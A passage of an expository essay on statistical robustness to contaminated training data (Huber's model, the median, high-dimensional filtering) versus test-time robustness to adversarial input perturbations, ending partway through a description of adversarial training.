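# Robustness to contaminated data and robustness to perturbed inputs: two guarantees that are often confused

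## What do statisticians and machine learning researchers each mean by "robust"?

In statistics, a method is robust if its answer stays close to the truth when some of the data are wrong or when the assumptions behind the method hold only roughly. Machine learning researchers also use the word to describe a trained model whose answer to an input stays the same when that input changes slightly. Both guarantees limit the harm that an adversary can do. In the first case, the adversary replaces a fraction ε of the sample before anyone fits a model to it. In the second, the adversary leaves the sample unchanged and moves a single input to the trained model by a distance of at most r.

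Suppose a company trains a classifier on 100,000 photographs of road signs. A contamination fraction ε of 0.01 lets an attacker replace 1,000 of those photographs with any images and labels he likes. A perturbation radius r of 0.01 instead limits how much he can change each pixel of a picture that the trained classifier is about to process, such as one of a stop sign. He can lighten or darken each pixel by up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but he can't alter the training photographs.

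### Estimators, predictors and the moment of fitting

An estimator is a rule that takes a whole sample and returns a number or a model. The mean, the median and the procedure that fits a straight line to data points are all estimators. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, write an estimator as a map from the sample's empirical distribution (the one that puts weight 1/n on each of the n observations) to a parameter. Training a neural network also fits this description, since it takes a training set and returns a list of weights.

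A predictor takes one input, such as a photograph, and returns one answer, such as "stop sign". Estimators often produce predictors, so a phrase like "a robust classifier" is ambiguous. It can mean that the procedure that produced the classifier tolerates bad training data, or that the classifier itself tolerates altered inputs.

Training time is when the estimator runs. Test time is everything afterwards, when the parameters are fixed and the predictor receives new inputs. Vepakomma's lecture notes, *Robustness in train and test time*, put robust statistics and data poisoning (deliberate corruption of the training data) under training time and adversarial perturbations under test time. This division seems hard to maintain, because the test-time half of the notes opens with pictures of what poisoned training data do to a classifier. Blanchet and colleagues draw much the same boundary, placing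 contamination before the statistician decides on a parameter and a shift in the deployment environment after.

To say how much harm either adversary does, one needs a loss. A loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number for how badly the model with parameters θ does on the data point z, for example the squared error of a forecast, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of θ is its expected loss on a fresh point from the true distribution P:

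R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from P.

Because P is unknown, the usual method, empirical risk minimization, chooses the θ with the smallest average loss on the sample, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ). This θ is the sample mean under squared error and the sample median under absolute error.

Contamination changes some of the zᵢ. The minimizer of the average moves, and the statistician ends up with a different θ, though the risk that matters is still the risk under the clean P. A test-time perturbation leaves θ exactly where it was and changes the point at which the loss is evaluated. (The corresponding measure of harm is the robust risk, the expected loss when every test input gives way to the worst point within r.)

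"Within r" depends on a norm, which is a rule for the length of a vector. The norm ball of radius r around an input x is the set of all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r. A radius is close to meaningless without its norm, because the same change can have very different lengths in different norms. For example, the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If someone changes every pixel by 0.1, the new image is at distance 0.1 from the old one in the maximum norm, which is the largest single change, and at distance 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

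### Box and Tukey: departures from assumptions

The statistical use of "robust" came out of a rubber and plastics laboratory. Box (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled a summer job in 1947 at Imperial Chemical Industries, where machines flexed samples of material until they broke. The standard analysis of such experiments assumed independent, normally distributed errors, and Box doubted both assumptions. The weakest link in a sample determines its breaking strength, so he had little reason to expect a normal distribution, and successive wear measurements on the same sample were surely correlated.

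In his 1953 paper, Box found that non-normal errors did little damage to tests that compare means but a great deal to tests that compare variances. This was a problem because some statisticians used a variance test, Bartlett's, to check first whether it was safe to compare means. Box compared this to putting out in a rowing boat to see if the sea was calm enough for a liner. He believed the paper was the first to use "robust" to mean insensitive to violated assumptions, and *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) also identifies it as the word's apparent first appearance.

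None of this involves an adversary. *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) defines the term only for departures from ideal assumptions "of a kind which occur in practice". A method could be robust in this sense and still fail when someone deliberately tries to break it.

In a 1960 paper, John Tukey showed how little contamination it takes to make the standard deviation a worse estimator of spread than the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean). He considered a population in which most observations come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a fraction ε come from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 3. On perfectly normal data, the standard deviation is better. The mean absolute deviation has a relative efficiency of 88%, so it needs roughly 114 observations to match the precision that the standard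 deviation gets from 100. Ronald Fisher's theory of maximum likelihood had seemed to settle the matter in favour of the standard deviation.

The standard deviation loses its advantage over the average absolute deviation at ε = 0.0018, when about two observations in a thousand come from the wider distribution. (Tukey printed 0.018; Kafadar gives the correct value and credits it to Peter Huber.) Squaring gives these rare observations too much weight. At that ε, the population's average absolute deviation rises by 0.4% and its variance by 1.4%, but its fourth moment, on which the precision of the standard deviation depends, rises by 14%.

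Tukey's point was that no one looking at a histogram would spot two such observations in a thousand. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers this his decisive contribution. Others had used such mixtures as early as 1886, but Tukey was apparently the first to see that some conventional procedures are extremely sensitive to deviations that seem negligible. Huber's 1964 paper turned the contaminated population into a formal model. Chance's *The Role of Robust Statistics in Private Data Analysis* (2020) dates the start of robust statistics as an active field to that paper.

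Statisticians came to want a compromise from a robust method. Cook's *Robust statistics* lists Huber's three requirements: the method should be nearly optimal if its assumptions hold, small deviations from them should worsen its performance only slightly, and somewhat larger ones should not be catastrophic.

Even statisticians have used the word in different ways. Huber notes that Tukey's 1960 paper dealt with small changes in the population, but that Tukey later preferred "resistance", meaning that the estimate changes little under small changes in the sample. A theorem of Frank Hampel's makes the two equivalent for most practical purposes. Box thought that the model should be robust and that nobody should tamper with the data. At one meeting, Box reminded Tukey that it was Box who had invented the term and that he could define it however he pleased.

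### Szegedy and colleagues: adversarial examples

The machine learning sense grew out of experiments on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) started from the natural expectation that a network good at recognizing objects should be "robust to small perturbations of its input", because a tiny change to a picture does not change what the picture shows.

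To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to x that would make the network output that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched for a suitable weight. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye but that the network misclassified. They named these images adversarial examples. The definition has hardly changed since; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that leads the model to a wrong output.

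The paper's most relevant result here is a comparison of crafted changes with random noise. One of the MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. Crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger distortion, caused no errors. The network was therefore very robust to noise but had no robustness to an adversary, and testing with random noise would not have revealed the problem. The network would have counted as robust under Box's restriction to departures that occur in practice.

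Szegedy and colleagues also tested simple linear classifiers in the same experiments, and changes of about the same size made them misclassify inputs too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that people had often read the results as a flaw in deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers have the same problem.

Like Tukey's discovery, this one showed that a change too slight to notice can seriously harm a method that otherwise looks excellent. The change is slight in Tukey's case because it affects very few observations, and in an adversarial example because no pixel's value changes much.

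### Two ways for a change to be small

Mathematicians have a distance for each kind of smallness. Let X be a clean observation and X' its corrupted counterpart. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) puts the two side by side: a bound on total variation limits P(X ≠ X'), the probability that the two differ, and a bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance limits E‖X − X'‖, the expected distance between them. (The paper writes ε for both limits, which does not help a reader who is trying to keep them apart.)

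The full definitions add one step. Two distributions P and P' do not come with their observations already matched up, so one considers every possible coupling, meaning every way of drawing X from P and X' from P' as a pair, and takes the most favourable:

- Total variation: TV(P, P') = the minimum over couplings of P(X ≠ X').
- Wasserstein-1: W₁(P, P') = the minimum over couplings of E‖X − X'‖.

Without the minimum, merely shuffling a list of numbers would count as a change.

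Ten thermometer readings, for example, might run from 19.1 to 20.9 in steps of 0.2, with a mean and median of 20.0. A fault in the logger could change the last reading to 1020.9, or a miscalibrated thermometer could make every reading 0.1 too high.

| | Mean | Median | Total variation from clean | Wasserstein-1 from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean readings | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reading in ten becomes 1020.9 | 120.0 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 100 |
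| Every reading 0.1 too high | 20.1 | 20.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The logger fault is small in total variation but very large in Wasserstein distance. The miscalibration is tiny in Wasserstein distance, but its total variation is 1, the maximum, because none of the new readings equals any of the old ones. An error of 0.001 on every reading would also give a total variation of 1. As *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) explains, total variation depends only on whether two points are equal, not on how far apart they are.

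A small total variation does not keep the Wasserstein distance small either. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) notes that replacing an ε fraction of a sample is equivalent to a total variation of at most ε between the clean and corrupted samples. It adds that the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and its contaminated version grows without limit as the outliers move further away, even with ε fixed. If the logger had written a million, the total variation would still be 0.1. So a guarantee against one kind of change does not by itself provide a guarantee against the other.

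Real data contain both outliers and small perturbations. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* gives the example of hospitals with different imaging techniques, where each scan from one hospital differs slightly from what another would have produced. Discarding outliers can't correct these differences because they affect every scan.

A Wasserstein-1 (W₁) bound still differs from a perturbation radius, because the radius r caps how far each point moves, while W₁ caps the average movement. If each of the ten readings moves by at most 0.1 degrees, then W₁ is at most 0.1. The converse fails, because a W₁ bound of 0.1 also allows one reading to move by a full degree if the other nine don't move.

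A paper's vocabulary is an unreliable guide to the problem it studies. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* uses that distance to measure the error of an estimate after an adversary replaces a fraction of the sample, while *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* uses it to measure the corruption itself. The word "adversarial" is also ambiguous. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) uses "adversarial contamination" as another name for corruption bounded in total variation. The term implies a malicious opponent, which Box never had in mind, but this opponent never changes a test input.

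## What does a contamination guarantee promise?

A contamination guarantee bounds how far an estimate can be from the truth when an adversary corrupts at most a fraction ε of the sample. The size of the bound depends on how the adversary may corrupt that fraction and on what the statistician can safely assume about the rest of the data.

### Huber's model and the adaptive adversary

Huber's 1964 paper treats the observations as independent draws from a mixture,

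F = (1 − ε)P + εH,

where P is the clean distribution and H can be any distribution at all. Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. The statistician knows ε and the family that P belongs to (normal distributions, say), but knows nothing about H and can't see which observations came from it. Tukey's mixture is the special case in which H is a wider normal distribution. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a parametric model to be approximately valid.

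Huber's adversary is fairly weak. He has to choose H before anyone draws the data, and he can add bad points but can't remove good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a stronger adversary, who looks at all n clean observations and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. This is called adaptive, or strong, contamination. An adversary of intermediate strength may shift P by up to ε in total variation, which lets him remove probability mass as well as add it, but only before he sees the sample.

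In the road-sign example, Huber's adversary mixes in about 1,000 photographs from a source that he picked in advance. The adaptive adversary goes through all 100,000 and replaces the 1,000 whose loss will do the most damage. Hopkins (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, also gives him unlimited computing power and knowledge of the algorithm that the statistician is about to run, and treats the result as a natural model of data poisoning. (The notes also call this model "Huber contamination", so it is worth checking the definition and not just the name.)

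An estimator that withstands the adaptive adversary also copes with a model that is slightly wrong, which was Box's original worry. Hopkins gives a short proof. Suppose nobody tampers with the data, but they come from a distribution within total variation ε of the one the statistician assumed. One can then pair each observation with a draw from the assumed distribution so that the two differ with probability at most ε. It is very rare for more than 2εn of the n pairs to differ, so an adaptive adversary who may replace 2εn points could almost always have produced the same sample. A guarantee against 2ε contamination therefore also covers a model that is wrong by ε in total variation.

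No guarantee of this kind is possible once ε reaches 1/2. If half of the sample comes from one distribution and half from another, no algorithm can determine which half is corrupted. It can at best return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth.

### The median under 10% contamination

Let P be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), let ε be 0.1, and suppose that H puts all its mass at 100. The mean of the mixture is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The median is the point m with half of the total mass to its left. All of that mass is clean, so m solves

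0.9 · Φ(m) = 0.5,

where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14. If the adversary moves his outliers from 100 to a million, the mean rises to 100,000 and the median stays at 0.14.

No H can move the median further than this. Loh (2023) derives in the course slides *Robust statistics* that the worst error is, in general, Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which the adversary reaches by putting all the contamination on one side. An adaptive adversary can move the median further by removing 10% of the sample, all from the left half, and putting the replacements on the right. The median then moves to the 60th percentile of the clean distribution, which is 0.25.

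Collecting more data reduces chance error but not the error from contamination. With 100 observations from the mixture, the sample median has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the two kinds of error are about the same size. With a million observations, the standard deviation falls to 0.0014, and nearly all the remaining error comes from contamination.

No estimator can get around this. Take the two clean distributions N(−0.14, 1) and N(0.14, 1). At every point, take the higher of the two densities and multiply it by 0.9. The area under the resulting curve is 1 (using the unrounded value of m), so the curve is a probability density. It also lies on or above 0.9 times each normal density, so either distribution can produce it when mixed with 10% contamination from a suitable H. The same data could therefore have come from a clean mean of −0.14 with one kind of contamination or from a clean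 mean of 0.14 with another. Even an infinite sample won't distinguish them, so an estimator that returns a single number must be wrong by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases.

The median therefore has the smallest possible worst-case bias in Huber's model. Diakonikolas and Kane use a similar argument to show that every estimator of a normal mean, in any number of dimensions, has a worst-case error of at least order ε. In their terms, consistent estimation (an error that shrinks to zero as the sample grows) is impossible under contamination.

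### Breakdown point, influence function and worst-case error

The oldest measures of robustness each describe one part of this behaviour. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n observations it is 1/n, since one bad point is enough. For the median it is about 1/2, and Loh notes that no translation-invariant estimator does better. (An estimator is translation-invariant if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. Without this condition, a rule that ignores the data and always answers 17 would win, because it never breaks down.)

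The breakdown point is a crude measure because it gives only the fraction of contamination at which the error can become unlimited. An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be badly wrong at much lower fractions.

The influence function describes the opposite extreme, an infinitesimal amount of contamination at a single point x. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator takes on a distribution F, and Δₓ for the distribution with all its mass at x. Then

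IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

For the mean, the influence function is x minus the mean of F, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median, it is +1/(2f(m)) for points to the right of m and −1/(2f(m)) for points to the left, where f is the density of F. For the standard normal distribution, this is ±1.25, however far away x is. The largest absolute value of the influence function is the gross-error sensitivity, and under mild conditions the median has the smallest one in a broad class of location estimators. (Researchers have since applied influence functions to neural networks.)

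Worst-case error over the contamination set is the most informative measure because it gives a value for every ε. For small ε it is roughly ε times the gross-error sensitivity, and it becomes infinite at the breakdown point. Its values for the median of N(0, 1) in Huber's model are as follows.

| Contamination fraction ε | Worst error of the median | ε × 1.25 | Error of the mean, outliers at 100 |
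|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 0.61 | 49 |

In a textbook that Loh excerpts, Hampel and colleagues give the rule of thumb that, in simple location problems, the influence function predicts the error quite accurately up to a quarter of the breakdown point and is still usable up to half of it. At half of the median's breakdown point, ε = 0.25, the predicted error is 0.31 and the true value is 0.43, so "usable" seems a little generous. They credit Huber with a 1972 comparison of the two measures to the stability of a bridge, in which the influence function describes the effect of a tiny disturbance and the breakdown point is the disturbance at which the bridge collapses.

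Blanchet and colleagues report a general formula for the best worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. Up to constants, it is the larger of two quantities: the error that would remain with clean data, and the largest gap between two parameter values that contamination can hide. Only the first shrinks as the sample grows.

### Huber's 1964 theorem and his loss function

The median has the smallest worst-case bias, but other estimators can have lower variance. On clean normal data, the median needs about 157 observations to match the precision that the mean gets from 100. Huber looked for an estimator that loses little precision when the data are clean and whose variance stays limited when they are contaminated.

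He considered estimators that minimize Σ ρ(xᵢ − θ) over θ for some function ρ, as the mean does for squared error and the median for absolute error. Let ψ be the derivative of ρ, which measures how hard an observation pulls on the estimate. When F is symmetric, the variance of the estimate in a large sample is approximately

(1/n) · E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

For the mean, ψ(t) = t, and the numerator contains the variance of H, which the adversary can make as large as he likes. If ψ never exceeds some constant k in absolute value, contamination adds at most εk² to the numerator, and the variance stays finite. Huber's loss meets this condition and behaves like squared error near the centre:

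- ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k
- ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k

An observation within k of the estimate pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, as it would with the mean. Beyond k the pull is constant, as it is with the median, so a thermometer reading of 1020.9 pulls no harder than one k degrees above the estimate. A very large k gives the mean, and a very small k gives the median.

Huber's theorem is that, for the right k, this estimator has the smallest possible worst-case variance over all symmetric H. The proof finds a saddle point. Among all the contaminated distributions there is a least favourable one, which looks like 0.9 times a normal density in the middle (for ε = 0.1) and has exponential tails beyond k. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for that distribution, so nothing beats it there, and its variance under every other symmetric contamination is no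 larger. The condition that the least favourable density must integrate to 1 determines k:

1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k,

where φ is the standard normal density. For ε = 0.01 the solution is about 1.95, and for ε = 0.1 it is 1.14. Multiplying each variance by n makes the estimators easy to compare.

| Estimator | Variance × n, clean normal data | Variance × n, worst symmetric H with ε = 0.1 |
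|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Huber's, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.94 |

An 8% loss on clean data is small compared with the benefit of limiting the damage from contamination. Hampel later derived the same estimator by minimizing the variance on clean normal data subject to a bound on the influence function.

Restricting H to symmetric distributions is a weakness, though. Symmetric contamination makes an estimate noisier without shifting it, but an adversary need not contaminate the data symmetrically. If all the outliers are on the right, as in the example above, Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 is off by 0.17, slightly more than the median's 0.14. With a large sample, this shift matters far more than the variance. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, dropped the symmetry assumption and looked for estimators that minimize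 a combination of bias and variance.

### Why the median fails in many dimensions

Machine learning data have many coordinates, and the obvious way to extend the median is to take it separately in each coordinate. Each coordinate of the estimate then has an error of order ε. In d dimensions, these errors can combine into a Euclidean error of order ε√d.

Suppose the clean data have 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, so the true mean is the zero vector, and the adversary places 10% of the points at (1, 1, …, 1). In each coordinate, the contaminated points are only one standard deviation from the mean. The median of each coordinate moves by 0.14, as before, so the vector of medians is 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 units from the true mean. The ordinary mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, or 10 units in total, so the coordinate-wise median is worse than the mean here.

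Discarding outliers first does not help either. In this example, the clean points and the planted ones all lie about √10,000 = 100 from the true mean, so a rule that discards distant points would have to discard most of the clean data to catch the planted points. Diakonikolas and Kane add that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order ε√d when all the outliers lie in the same direction.

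The Tukey median avoids the problem by using every direction, not only the coordinate axes. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth.

A short calculation shows why the dimension drops out. Suppose an adaptive adversary replaces 10% of a very large sample from N(μ, I), the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. Every hyperplane through μ has half of the clean data on each side, and the adversary can remove at most 10% of the sample, so μ has a depth of at least 0.4, and so does the deepest point. For a point at distance s from μ, consider the hyperplane through it that is perpendicular to the line from μ. The far side contains a share 1 − Φ(s) of the clean data and at most another 10% of planted points. For the depth to reach 0.4, 1 − Φ(s) must be at least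 0.3, so s can be at most 0.52. This matches Loh's bound for large samples, Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε), which does not depend on d. The coordinate-wise median, 14 units from μ, has a depth of only about 0.1.

Nobody knows how to compute the Tukey median efficiently. The problem is NP-hard in general, and Loh writes that it takes on the order of n^(d−1) operations, which is 10²⁷ for 1,000 points in 10 dimensions. For decades, statisticians therefore had no estimator that was both accurate in high dimensions and practical to compute.

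### Filtering

This changed in 2016, when Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart found a polynomial-time estimator whose error does not grow with the dimension. At about the same time, Lai, Rao and Vempala found one whose error grows only with √(log d). Diakonikolas and Kane explain the main idea in terms of variance. Outliers in random directions largely cancel out, so an algorithm can leave them in. Outliers can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie in roughly the same direction, which detectably increases the variance in that direction.

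If an ε fraction of the points shifts the mean by s in some direction v, those points must lie, on average, s/ε from the true mean in that direction. They therefore add at least ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the average squared distance from the true mean along v. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the planted points shift the mean by 10 units along the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1)/100. The variance in that direction is about 901, compared with 1 for clean data. The variance of each coordinate is only 0.99, so checking the coordinates one at a time would not reveal the increase.

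An algorithm does not need to try every direction to find the suspicious one. The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, which a computer can find quickly. The filtering algorithm uses it as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction v in which the variance is largest.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, return the mean and stop.
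4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along v, remove or down-weight the most extreme points, and go back to step 1.

The fourth step will sometimes remove clean points, because the outliers may overlap with them, but it needs to remove at least as many outliers as clean points. In one version, each point's score is its squared distance from the mean along v. The algorithm sets all but the εn largest scores to zero and removes each point with a probability proportional to its score. When the variance along v is far too large, the outliers account for at least half of the total score, so on average at least half of the removed points are outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least 2/3, no more than a 6ε fraction of the clean points is ever missing from the sample.

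In the example, one round is enough. Along the diagonal, the contaminated mean is at 10, the clean points are near 0 and the planted points are at 100, so the planted points have scores of about 8,100 and the clean ones of about 100. An adversary could escape detection by placing the points only one unit from the true mean along v, where they would not raise the variance, but they would then shift the mean by only 0.1.

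Removal need not be random. Vepakomma describes a version that starts with equal weights and repeatedly reduces the weights of the points that cause the excess variance. This can make the result deterministic, but Diakonikolas and Kane report that it tends to be slower in practice, since it may need as many as εn rounds. On real datasets with planted outliers, randomized filtering usually finished in a few rounds. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a filter that provably needs few rounds. The number grows only as a power of log(d/ε), and the total running time is close to proportional to nd, the size of the dataset, even against the adaptive adversary.

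### Stability and the rates

Filtering needs the clean data to be well behaved, because otherwise an adversary could do serious damage just by deleting points. The formal condition is stability. A set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable around the true mean μ if, for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a 1 − ε fraction of S,

- the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value, and
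- the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

So no one can move the mean by more than δ, or the variance in any direction by more than δ²/ε, by deleting an ε fraction of the points. (The 1 assumes that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. If the covariance matrix is known, a linear transformation of the data achieves this.)

Stability links the variance check to the error. Suppose S is stable and the adversary has replaced an ε fraction of it. If the corrupted sample's variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, then its mean is within order δ + √(ελ) of μ. The filter can continue until λ is of order δ²/ε, at which point the error is of order δ. The procedure's accuracy therefore depends on how small a δ the clean distribution allows.

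For normal data, δ is small. Deleting the top 1% of a large standard normal sample lowers its mean by only 0.027. δ can be larger when the tails are heavier. Suppose a quantity is 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is just under 1, but an adversary who deletes 1% of the sample can remove every 10, leaving only zeros. No algorithm could then tell whether the true mean was 0.1 or 0.

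| Assumption about the clean data | Sample size, up to constants and logarithms | Error of the efficient algorithm | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) | ε |
| Tails no heavier than normal, variance 1 in every direction | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Bounded k-th moments, variance 1 in every direction | d/ε^(2−2/k) | ε^(1−1/k) | ε^(1−1/k) |
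| Variance at most σ² in every direction | d/ε | σ√ε | σ√ε |

All of these errors are up to a constant factor, and none depends on d once the sample is large enough, though that can take a lot of data. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is a million points. The algorithm also needs ε as an input, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true contamination fraction is larger.

The efficient algorithm falls short of the theoretical optimum only in the first row. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a more elaborate filter closes the gap if the adversary can only add points. Against the adaptive adversary, any algorithm in the Statistical Query model, which covers methods that work from averages over the data, would need more than polynomial time to close it. Hopkins states the efficient rate for normal data under adaptive contamination as order ε, but given that lower bound, the notes probably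 omit the logarithmic factor for simplicity.

The last row matters most in practice, since few real datasets have normal tails. Earlier analyses of filtering for such data gave error bounds that were far from optimal when the allowed chance of failure was very small. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, showed that the flaw was in the analyses. A large part of the clean sample is almost always stable, even if the whole is not, and one can count the remaining points as outliers. Existing filters then achieve the optimal error with nearly the confidence that normal data would allow.

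### What the guarantee covers

For a mean, a contamination guarantee bounds the distance between the estimate and the clean population's mean, whatever the adversary does with his ε fraction of the data. This also limits the risk on clean data, because under squared error an estimate's risk exceeds the minimum by its squared distance from the true mean. The median's error of 0.14, for example, raises the risk from 1 to about 1.02.

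The guarantee also covers fitted models. Diakonikolas and Kane argue that an efficient robust mean estimator can serve as a building block for any learning task that minimizes an expected loss, such as linear regression. The target is the parameter θ that minimizes the loss on the clean population, and the guarantee limits how far the fitted model can be from it.

The guarantee doesn't cover the miscalibrated thermometer, which slightly changes every reading, because it allows changes to only a fraction ε < 1 of them. It doesn't cover the altered picture of a stop sign either, because it compares the fitted θ with the θ that clean data would have given, and that comparison involves no test input. An estimator that recovered the clean θ exactly would satisfy the guarantee, but if the classifier with that θ changes its output when someone lightens a few pixels by 0.01, so does the robustly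 fitted one.

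## What does a test-time guarantee promise?

A test-time guarantee limits the harm an adversary can do by moving a trained model's input a distance of at most r. Some of these guarantees cover a single input, and others cover the average over all the inputs the model may receive.

### Robust risk

Let each data point consist of an input x and a label y. The robust risk of θ at perturbation radius r is

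Rᵣ(θ) = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, (x′, y)) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The adversary knows the model and sees each input before picking x′, but can't change the label. At r = 0 the robust risk is the ordinary risk R(θ), and it never falls as r grows, because a larger ball gives the adversary more points to choose from. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust risk is the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified point within distance r. The remaining share is the robust accuracy.

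An input counts as a failure if the network misclassifies even one point in the ball around it. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that this is the wrong standard when the changes are random. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans, with some noise added by each hospital's equipment. The network might withstand any adversary on 80% of the scans and still make frequent mistakes under random noise on the other 20%. Patients would be better off with a network that is right under 95% of random changes, even if an adversary could fool it more often. The paper therefore proposes averaging the loss over random changes. That average offers little protection against someone who chooses the change, as Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with Gaussian noise showed.

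Wang and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about what an adversarial example is. Some require only that the altered input gets a different label from the original, while others require that it gets a wrong label. A classifier that returns "stop sign" for every picture has no adversarial examples under the first definition, although it is wrong about every other sign. Robust risk counts wrong labels, whereas a certificate for a single input usually guarantees only that the label won't change.

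### The linear case

For a linear classifier, one can calculate the worst perturbation exactly. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the prediction be sign(w·x), where w is a vector of weights. The prediction is right when the margin y(w·x) is positive. If the adversary adds δ to the input, the margin becomes

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ).

He wants the last term to be as negative as possible. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·u takes over all vectors u of norm at most 1. A perturbation of norm at most r can therefore lower the margin by r‖w‖* and no more. So the prediction survives every such perturbation exactly when

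y(w·x) > r‖w‖*.

(This counts a score of exactly 0 as an error.) Under the maximum norm, the adversary can move every coordinate by the full r in whichever direction pushes the score toward an error, so the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

When w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and y = +1, the margin is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. For perturbations measured in the maximum norm, the dual norm of w is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the prediction is safe if r is below 1.1/3.5 ≈ 0.31. At r = 0.2, the worst perturbation is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which lowers the margin by 0.7 to 0.4. At r = 0.4, the adversary can move x to (0.2, 0.7, 0), where the score is −0.3 and the prediction is wrong. Under the Euclidean norm, the length of w is about 2.29, so the prediction is safe if r is below 1.1/2.29 ≈ 0.48.

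The formula also suggests why crafted changes do much more harm than noise when the input has many coordinates. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and each weight is +1 or −1. A crafted change of 0.1 per pixel lowers the margin by 78.4. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel typically changes it by only 2.8 (0.1 × √784), because most of the random changes cancel out.

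For any loss that falls as the margin rises, the robust risk of a linear classifier is its ordinary risk with r‖w‖* subtracted from every margin. One can therefore minimize the robust risk directly, without searching for adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training

Neural networks have no such formula, so training has to include a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to find the θ with the smallest robust risk:

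min over θ of E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, (x′, y)) ].

The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is training. Under the maximum norm, one update of the weights works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in the ball of radius r around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
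3. If a pixel is now more than r from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and change the weights to lower the loss.

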